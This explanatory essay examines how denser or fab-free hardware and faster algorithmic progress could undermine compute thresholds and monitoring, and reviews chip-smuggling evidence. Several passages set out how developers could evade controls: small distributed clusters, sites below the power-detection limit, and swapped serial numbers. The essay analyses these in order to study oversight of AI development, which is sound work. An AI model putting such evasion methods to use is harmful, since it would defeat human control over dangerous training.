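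A memory that stored one bit per cubic nanometre, which nobody has built, would fit the whole training state in a cube 50 micrometres wide, narrower than many human hairs. At 47 cubic nanometres per bit, the volume of the molecular transistor that Merkle, Freitas and Allis designed, the cube would be 0.18 millimetres wide. Either memory would take up much less space than the rod logic.

Training a trillion-parameter model to 10^26 FLOP takes 17 trillion tokens. If each token takes 17 bits, enough to distinguish about 130,000 different tokens, the data comes to 35 terabytes. The machine reads it at an average of 33 million bits per second, which an ordinary home internet connection can supply. The finished model is small too. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights (parameters) of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

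Moving data between memory and processor is a harder problem. Fetching a bit from present memory takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules, so on CMOS at its estimated limit, each 16-bit number fetched has to be used in about 23,000 operations, or memory will use more energy than arithmetic. A processor can do this by multiplying large blocks of numbers, but a block 23,000 numbers wide takes up about a gigabyte of memory close to the arithmetic circuits.

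An ideal machine would also need a new kind of memory. If the developer updated the parameters after every 10 million tokens, or 1.7 million times in all, reading and rewriting the training state for each update would move about 4 × 10^20 bits over the whole run. With present memory this would take about 250 watts, some 750 times the third of a watt needed for the ideal arithmetic. The whole computer could run on a third of a watt only if every part of it improved as much as its logic.

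### Dividing the machine into specks

Small pieces of hardware cool more easily than one large piece. The largest cube of rod logic that ordinary cooling could handle is about six micrometres wide, slightly smaller than a red blood cell. The run would need 5.4 million of these cubes, each executing about two trillion instructions per second and giving off 0.2 milliwatts. If the run used today's tiny computers instead, it would need 2.5 × 10^17 of the University of Michigan's temperature sensors, which would draw 4 gigawatts and fill 10 million cubic metres.

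No speck could train the model alone, because the training state would fill about 590 specks even at one bit per cubic nanometre. The specks would have to split it up and constantly exchange results. If the model has 100 layers, each about 29,000 numbers wide, around 1.8 trillion bits per second have to cross from each layer to the next and back. One Rubin's link to its neighbours can carry more than ten times that, but the specks would need a similar link at a microscopic scale. They would probably have to sit close together in a coolant, connected by wires or light.

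Separate groups of specks could each hold a complete copy of the model and process different data, but they would need to combine their corrections at every update, which in this example happens every five seconds. With 16-bit numbers, each group would have to send two terabytes per update, which would take more than four hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The groups would therefore have to cut their traffic about 3,000-fold by synchronising less often or compressing the corrections. Barnett lists this kind of distributed training among the main ways a developer could use many small clusters to avoid a compute limit.

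The specks would therefore be hard to see but could not work as scattered dust.

### How fast training methods improve

Researchers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. This is called algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better data. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, a hundredfold reduction takes 2 / log₁₀ g years.

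Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of g that range from about 1.1 to 300. It gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6, based on research from 2024.

Part of the problem is a lack of data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon reach the top scores on benchmarks, so researchers may have only a handful of models to calculate a trend from. Some researchers also assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the critic Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could give a rate of progress up to nine times slower than one prominent estimate.

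One of the highest estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation where Barnett works. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the lowest compute used to reach a given capability has fallen. A weighted average across capability levels gives a 60-fold fall per year, but the weights are subjective, and the median across levels is only 16-fold.

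Experiments give much lower figures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier finding that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removing one improvement at a time to see how much more compute each model then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 if their separate effects had multiplied.

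Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run. One was the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If they are right, much of the measured progress came from companies using these two ideas in ever larger runs, and a developer with a small hidden computer would benefit less from them. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI is wary of extending their results to runs 100,000 times larger.

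Data may explain another part of the gap. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the model designs and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9 times a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds growth of about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed. That figure leaves out better data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of progress.

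Progress may have accelerated in 2026. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also lower the loss, so algorithms aren't necessarily improving seven times faster. Still, an estimate of g based on models from before 2026 could now be too low.

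### A hundredfold reduction

The price of using AI has also fallen quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest for new capabilities, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

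*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes about a factor of 3 to better algorithms. These prices also reflect cheaper chips, competition and profit margins, and they don't include the cost of training.

The next table compares these rates with the improvement in chips' energy efficiency.

| Estimate | What falls | Rate per year | Years to fall a hundredfold |
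|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's two chip trends | Energy per operation | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 14 to 18 |
| Gundlach | Training compute, fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | 10 |
| Patel and Han | Training compute, small models | 1.9 times | 7 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Training compute | 2 to 6 times | 3 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Training compute | 10 times | 2 |
| MIRI, median and weighted average | Training compute | 16 and 60 times | 1.7 and 1.1 |
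| Roodman and Bye | Price of running a model | 13 times | 1.8 |

Even by the lowest of these estimates, algorithms improve faster than chips. The two gains multiply, since better algorithms reduce the number of operations and better chips reduce the energy each operation uses.

By Epoch AI's best guess, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 10^24 in two years. A 100-day run would then need about 290 H100s, or a single rack of 72 Rubins. A little under four years from now, one Rubin could do the run in 100 days. If the compute needed fell threefold a year instead of tenfold, that would take eight years, and if it fell 1.6-fold, nineteen. The model would also have to fit in the chip's memory, which limits it to about 18 billion parameters with the usual training method. This could happen without any new hardware, whereas CMOS would take at least 15 years to reach its estimated limit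 at the present pace.

Algorithmic progress must eventually stop, but perhaps not soon. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American state threshold. In 2025 it projected that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP, and estimated that software might eventually become about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient. Training an equally capable model would then take 10^17 FLOP, or about four minutes on one H100.

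That seems too optimistic for a model that also has to store a lot of knowledge. With 10^17 FLOP, a developer could train a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens, and so few parameters could store only a small fraction of the knowledge in a large model. Forethought calls its note rough, but even a much smaller improvement would put very capable models below the threshold.

### Raising the threshold or lowering it

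Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, and larger budgets are a reason to raise it. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly. This makes sense if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models.

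Barnett concludes the opposite for a treaty meant to prevent dangerous models altogether. The limit has to fall as methods improve, because a dangerous capability is still dangerous when it takes less compute to produce. Eventually the limit would be low enough to cover hardware that ordinary people own, and Barnett thinks that regulating compute would then probably become infeasible. The treaty proposal therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. That would be very hard to police, since much of it consists of ideas and small experiments.

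A limit based on a model's loss would automatically adjust to better methods. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on such limits and cross each one only when they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Outsiders also cannot estimate loss by counting chips, so enforcing the limit would require access to the model or trust in the developer.

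### Distillation and inference

Developers can use distillation to cut the compute needed for a capable model without waiting for better methods. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The saving depends on someone having already trained the larger model, so a threshold could still catch the first developer to reach a dangerous capability but miss those who copy it. Copies may follow quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on one consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks.

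Developers can also make a model more capable by spending more compute on inference, which means running the model after training. The model might reason for longer, or try a problem many times and choose the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers straight away, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can do much more work on each answer. None of the thresholds Ansari reviews sets a duty based on inference.

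Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Very heavy inference might still need a large cluster, but capacity for inference is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that, once memory and communication between chips are taken into account, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

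Compact hardware would also widen this gap. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the machine that trained the trillion-parameter model in 100 days could then produce up to 5.8 million tokens per second. Hardware near Landauer's limit could run hundreds of thousands of copies of the model at once on a few watts.

### Hooker's criticism and the replies

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls them shortsighted and likely to fail. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. No model in use at the time met the threshold in President Biden's executive order. Hooker took this as a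 sign that the rules addressed imagined future risks more than the harms of existing models.

The replies that Ansari summarises concede much of this. Pistillo and colleagues defend thresholds as a practical tool but want regulators to test models' capabilities and monitor them after release as well. Erben and colleagues propose detailed rules for measuring cumulative training compute and updating the threshold, but leave inference as an open problem. Ansari concludes that a threshold is useful for deciding which models to examine but cannot regulate AI by itself.

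Hooker's objection is strongest against a law that treats a model as safe because its training compute was low. It is weaker against a law that uses compute to decide whom to question first, because a large run still costs a lot of money and usually produces a capable model. The state laws and the EU's rules mostly use compute in this second way. A treaty that bans training above a fixed amount of compute depends much more on the number, because dangerous models must require more compute than the limit and every run above it must be detectable.

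## What monitoring proposals assume about the hardware

Most proposals for monitoring AI hardware assume that powerful chips come from a few known factories and that a large training run needs a large building. Denser chips would undermine only the second assumption, while powerful hardware made without a chip factory could undermine both.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: finding existing hardware, tracking new hardware, and making sure nobody uses monitored hardware to break the rules. Ansari lists 20 mechanisms that could help and rates each as deployable now, feasible in the near term, dependent on further research, or speculative. The mechanisms deployable now suit a government regulating companies on its own territory. A treaty between rivals would rely more on devices such as tamper-resistant meters inside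 chips, which exist only as designs.

### Registries and control of fabs

A chip registry records who owns each advanced chip and where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a system in which owners register their chips with a central regulator and every sale requires an update. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) also proposes tracking transfers, through reports from makers and resellers, and adds a unique identity for each chip and random audits.

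The most detailed draft treaty is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would give countries 120 days to submit a register of their larger clusters, with serial numbers where available, and require an update every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the approval of an international body. Even a broken chip would stay on the register until that body certified its destruction.

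Ansari considers a registry feasible in the near term because fewer than two dozen plants could make chips more advanced than 14 nanometres in 2023.

Fab controls apply the same idea earlier in the supply chain, by restricting who can buy chipmaking tools and monitoring what the factories produce. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Under MIRI's proposal, inspectors would track each chip from fabrication to installation, and any fab they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Ansari rates equipment restrictions and fab monitoring as deployable now.

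Neither method finds chips that people already own. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company but has located only 15% of them in specific buildings. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That is more than 30 times the number of H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP, although nobody knows how widely those chips are scattered.

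### Signed usage reports and guarantee processors

A registry shows where a chip should be but not what it is doing. If the manufacturer gave a chip a counter and a secret key, the chip could report its own use by counting its operations and signing the total with the key. A regulator could then check that the report came from that chip and that nobody had altered it. The H100 already contains such keys and counters. Ansari doubts that the counters would withstand a hostile owner, since Nvidia designed them for debugging.

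*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger version, in which a separate "guarantee processor" would sit with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor all the chip's instructions and data. It could count FLOP, prove that a training run followed agreed rules, or stop the chip when a licence expired.

Rival governments would also have to trust the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest either an open design that each side can inspect or two processors made by opposing blocs, in a device that locks if their outputs differ. An international body would monitor the factories and inspect a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand.

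Nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had the feature. An owner with a good laboratory might still defeat the protection on a single chip. Ansari argues this is tolerable as long as tampering costs more than compliance and leaves traces an inspector could find, because even a state could hardly alter thousands of chips one at a time.

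### Location verification

Location verification uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, since light covers 3,000 kilometres in that time. Timing replies to several servers narrows down the chip's location.

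Ordinary network delays make the chip seem further away than it is, so the method is better at confirming which country the chip is in than which building. Ansari cites an estimate that the method would take several dozen servers and less than a million dollars over several years, and rates the software version as near-term. The method depends on the key staying inside the registered chip.

### Checks by cloud providers

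Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, which already record chip-hours, chip types and network use for billing. These records contain most of the information needed to calculate training compute from the hardware. Providers could also verify customers' identities, as banks do, and refuse service to anyone without a required licence.

AI training looks different from most other computing because it keeps many chips busy for a long time and makes them exchange a lot of data. Software using these signs has identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. Cloud providers also see only their own machines, so they can't monitor a developer who trains in its own data centre.

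Training large models requires fast links between chips, so some proposals would limit how quickly chips can communicate outside an approved group. The chips could then run finished models but not easily train large ones. Ansari rates limits built into the chip as speculative, and reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

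### On-site inspection

Inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers, measure power and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared training job to see whether the results match. Ansari rates inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of staff. Nuclear inspectors use technology to reduce the work. According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals.

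Inspection assumes that the hardware is in a manageable number of known places. MIRI's draft would make this a legal requirement by forbidding countries to spread AI chips across too many sites. It suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If the inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, the operator would have to switch it off, and the inspectors would check that it stayed off.

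### Detection by power, heat or satellite

Outside observers can look for a data centre's electricity use and cooling equipment, which works well for large sites. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and has far more cooling towers than is usual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones.

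Smaller sites look increasingly ordinary:

| Size in H100s | Power | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for the building's size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with common air-conditioning units |

Electricity records have the same weakness. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide probably use more than 10 megawatts, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 H100s. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

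The 10-megawatt limit comes from one small, public analysis, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Concealment would make sites of any size harder to detect. They think hiding a site of 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but cannot rule it out.

### The caps in proposed treaties

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in four proposals: MIRI's draft, the "Pause Button" plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre). The table's H100 counts are based on the chip's 16-bit speed.

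| Proposal | Bans training above | Bans clusters faster than | Requires monitoring or a licence above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | No limit | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No limit | Not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

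A limit on the speed of unmonitored clusters helps enforce a limit on total training compute. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore break the ban only very slowly.

The hardware needed to exceed MIRI's lower limits is harder to find. Scher and colleagues consider it easy to locate a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably easy with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think it may become quite difficult below 100. A run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days takes only about 290 H100s, so the treaty already has to rely on registers, sales records and informants rather than satellites.

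### If chips get denser but still come from fabs

The next table compares how each mechanism would fare with denser chips from known fabs and with hardware made without fabs.

| Mechanism | What it relies on | Denser chips from fabs | Hardware made without fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Few makers, recorded sales | Works, but each missing chip matters more | Has no production records to start from |
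| Fab controls | Few fabs and toolmakers | Work | Have no fab to control |
| Signed usage reports | A key and meter fitted by the maker | Work | Work only if the maker cooperates |
| Location verification | The speed of light, a key in the chip | Works | Works only if the maker cooperates |
| Cloud-provider checks | Developers who rent chips | Cover fewer developers if more can own enough hardware | Cover only machines that owners rent out |
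| On-site inspection | Few, known sites | Works, but there may be many more sites | Works only if someone finds the site |
| Power, heat and satellites | High power, distinctive cooling | Weaken, then fail | Fail unless the machine is large or inefficient |

Detecting training runs by their power use is already close to failing for some runs. If a developer could train entirely in 4-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's Rubin chips, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need a site of about 4 megawatts, well below the satellite test's 10-megawatt limit.

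Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to keep working at lower thresholds after detection of hidden sites has failed. They add that small, secret fabs might become feasible if the threshold fell far enough, but that these fabs would still be easier to find than the clusters that used their chips.

Statistical checks would need to become much stricter. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if a factory produced 1,000 compromised devices, testing one device in a thousand would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. If ten devices were enough for an illegal run, the same testing rate would have a 1% chance. Inspectors would have to test about a tenth of all production to get back to 63%. Ansari's point that nobody could tamper with thousands of chips individually also wouldn't apply to a run that needed only ten.

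Thresholds based on speed would cover much smaller machines if chips became more efficient. At the estimated efficiency limit of present chip technology, hardware as fast as 16 H100s would draw about 55 watts, roughly as much as a laptop. MIRI's draft would require an inspector to monitor a machine that could fit on a desk. If such machines became common, governments would have to raise the threshold, build meters into ordinary computers, or give up monitoring most of these machines.

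A registry also has to list the right products. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) argues that rules based on FLOP could overlook neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain by computing only when a signal arrives. It suggests measuring energy and delay per token instead. This gap is small at present. IBM's NorthPole, the paper's main example, runs trained models rather than training them, and a registry could add it by name.

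### If hardware is made without fabs

A molecular computer built in a private laboratory would not appear on any list an inspector could use to find it. A rod-logic computer for a run of 10^26 FLOP might use about a kilowatt, too little to stand out on an electricity bill.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that governments that control all new chips need to search for hidden hardware only once, when the treaty begins. If anyone with the right equipment could make more chips, governments would have to keep searching, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect searching to be the first task to fail.

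Treaty definitions might not cover such a machine either. MIRI's draft defines AI chips as a type of integrated circuit made with a process at least as advanced as 28 nanometres. Its registration rules apply to clusters of those chips, so a computer made of sliding molecular rods would probably fall outside them. The ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would still apply, because the draft defines training without reference to the hardware, but inspectors would have no register of these machines to check. The treaty's technical body could propose a wider definition, but that would not reveal where the machines were.

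### Consumer hardware

The closest present equivalent is consumer computer hardware, which comes from known fabs, but nobody records where each unit goes. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the research institute IAPS, reports that some gaming graphics cards can also handle demanding AI work and are largely exempt from US export controls. IAPS considers them possible substitutes for data-centre chips.

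*A Growing Yard*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes cloud companies in China and South Korea that offer or use Intel's general-purpose processors to run AI models. Few general-purpose processors are fast enough for export controls to apply, but CSET expects that proportion to grow.

Most proposals would not restrict consumer hardware. Aarne and Petrie think a treaty could probably exempt gaming cards and allow small amounts of unregistered computing, because the most powerful models need far more. MIRI chose its limit of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, partly to avoid affecting hobbyists. But it also proposes that governments make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone gathers smaller numbers of chips into a large cluster.

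The exemption makes sense while consumer hardware is slow. A 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 2,900 cards with a tenth of an H100's speed, and their connections would be much slower than a data centre's. One such card could perform only about 10^21 FLOP in a year.

Better training methods could change this without any new hardware. If the compute needed for a capability fell threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, then after about six years one card could do in a year what now takes 10^24 FLOP. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, that would take about three years. Memory might delay this, since a card with 32 gigabytes can train a model of only about two billion parameters by the usual method. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor all consumer computers, and say that trying would be morally undesirable.

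### What could replace counting chips

Governments could control the tools and materials used to make the hardware. The chemical weapons treaty is a precedent because it sorts chemicals by risk, restricts trade in ingredients and allows inspections at short notice. Controlling materials would work poorly if molecular computers were made mostly of carbon. *Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, describes a proposed technology for building products from common materials with every atom in its intended place. Coefficient Giving found little consensus about whether the technology is feasible or how anyone would develop it.

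The machines used to make the hardware would be easier to control, at least at first, if they were rare and expensive. But nobody yet knows which machines would be needed. Restricting every advanced microscope or DNA synthesiser would burden medicine and chemistry to guard against a computer that may never work. If the new machines could copy themselves, the controls might not last long.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise compute thresholds quickly as training methods improve. But lowering a threshold would not reveal hidden hardware. Ansari also cites a warning that a threshold low enough to block attacks by miniature AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.

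Limits on research are meant to keep the hardware from being invented. MIRI's draft restricts research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and new ways to make those chips. To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Far more people work in chemistry and materials science, so a ban broad enough to prevent molecular computing would be much harder to police.

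Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". Restrictions would also mean losing some benefits, since an efficient chip saves electricity whatever its owner uses it for. American law has restricted nuclear research since 1946, but it remains unresolved whether the Constitution allows the government to control nuclear information that is created privately.

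Rules on models and developers depend least on hardware. A government could license companies, test their models before release, require them to report incidents, and reward employees who expose violations. These rules can work well for a company that sells its models, because it has customers, staff and a reputation to protect. They are much weaker against a small secret group. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites also employ fewer people, so fewer insiders could report them.

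Testing models also comes too late for a treaty meant to prevent dangerous models from existing. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities rather than compute, but say nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

### Surveillance, concentrated power and time

Whoever monitors hardware gains power over the people who use it. Sastry and colleagues, who favour regulating compute, warn about threats to privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, and the concentration of power. Remote shutdown is especially contentious. Ansari expects many countries to reject a system that lets a few chip-producing states disable hardware elsewhere. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown might make the system more acceptable, but nobody has worked out the details of how this would operate.

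Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from the rules, which protects ordinary users as long as small machines are weak. If denser hardware made small machines powerful, a regulator would have to choose between leaving powerful machines unmonitored and monitoring the kind of machine people keep at home.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their treaty, such as the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it. They would limit abuse by keeping inspectors' powers narrow and dividing control between countries. This reply is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. For anyone who doubts that, the surveillance is a definite harm with only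 a speculative benefit.

Supporters can also argue that monitoring has to work only until researchers can make advanced AI safe, at which point MIRI's draft would lift its restrictions. Molecular computers are a weak objection to a pause of several years, since nobody has yet demonstrated a single gate of the kind Drexler designed.

Even a short pause would have to start with existing tools. On the timetable Ansari cites, tamper-resistant meters would become widespread between about 2031 and 2034 if work on them had begun in 2026. Governments have the leverage to require such meters because chipmaking is concentrated, and Ansari estimates that this concentration could erode by 2032 to 2036.

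Scher and colleagues, however, want a treaty that could last for decades. At the present pace, ordinary chips would reach their estimated efficiency limit in the 2040s, and better training methods could put dangerous models within reach of consumer hardware well before then. MIRI's draft would restrict research, in part to slow both trends. The longer a treaty has to last, the more it depends on those restrictions, which are among its most intrusive and least tested parts.

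## The record of chip tracking and export enforcement

Smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips into China since the United States restricted their export in 2022. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and come in servers with serial numbers, so they should be easier to trace than most computing hardware. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a law that would require exporters to check where the chips end up.

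### How many chips have reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers start from the known cases and estimate how many more went undetected. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. Those cases set a minimum, but the estimated total depends heavily on whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is assumed to stay hidden.

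Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts documented smuggling at nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is enough hardware to match an H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers. The true total would be about 600,000 if half of all smuggling stays hidden, and about 3 million if 90% does.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also used sellers' advertisements. Listings that stated the seller's stock offered an average of about 1,200 restricted chips in servers or 400 on separate cards. CNAS (2025) calculated that this implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS combined evidence like this in a statistical model. The table compares the results with a forecast that CNAS (2023) made before large-scale smuggling became public.

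| Source | Period | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 forecast | Each year | Thousands to tens of thousands of chips | Not given |
| CNAS, 2025 estimate | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | 140,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 estimate | Up to the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 660,000 |

The forecast was probably too low. CNAS had hoped that enforcement could keep smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what one AI lab needs. Epoch AI's median estimate puts smuggled chips at about a third of China's total computing power. If the owners gathered those chips into large clusters, they could carry out about 22 100-day training runs at once, each using 10^26 FLOP.

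China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At $34,000 per chip, the average for one large importer in the region, the gap would equal about 95,000 chips. Customs records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, so the gap is separate evidence for the larger estimates but doesn't prove them.

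Searching public documents for individual chips finds far fewer. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in six months of Chinese procurement records. It also traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Together they were worth about $15 million, less than 0.5% of the gap in the Malaysian records. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

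### A prosecution and an audit

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over illegal shipments of AI servers to China. Servers worth at least $2.5 billion reportedly went to OBON, a company in Bangkok (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). At $34,000 per chip, that would be about 74,000 chips, enough for two and a half threshold-sized runs at once.

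Running those servers would take more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. The charge is unproven, but an order that large from a little-known Thai company should have looked suspicious to anyone who compared it with the country's data-centre capacity. Grunewald finds that most of the alleged cases are similar, with an obscure company ordering far more chips than its business seems to need and still getting them.

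Chips can be hard to count even when their owner is known. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based importer with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

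After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not published how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even if every chip is now accounted for, Nvidia initially missed more than a third of them in its inspection. Nvidia was also inspecting one of its biggest customers in the region, which is a reason to want an independent inspector.

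Serial numbers have not solved the problem either. In written testimony to Congress in 2025, Gregory Allen described smugglers who knew an inspection was coming, copied the serial numbers of servers already in China, and attached them to other machines. An inspector who checked only the labels would have missed the substitution.

### Why chips are easy to lose

American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, so American police have few chances to intercept them. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Grunewald told the news site Transformer that in a typical scheme, a shell company in a country such as Malaysia legally imports the chips, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*).

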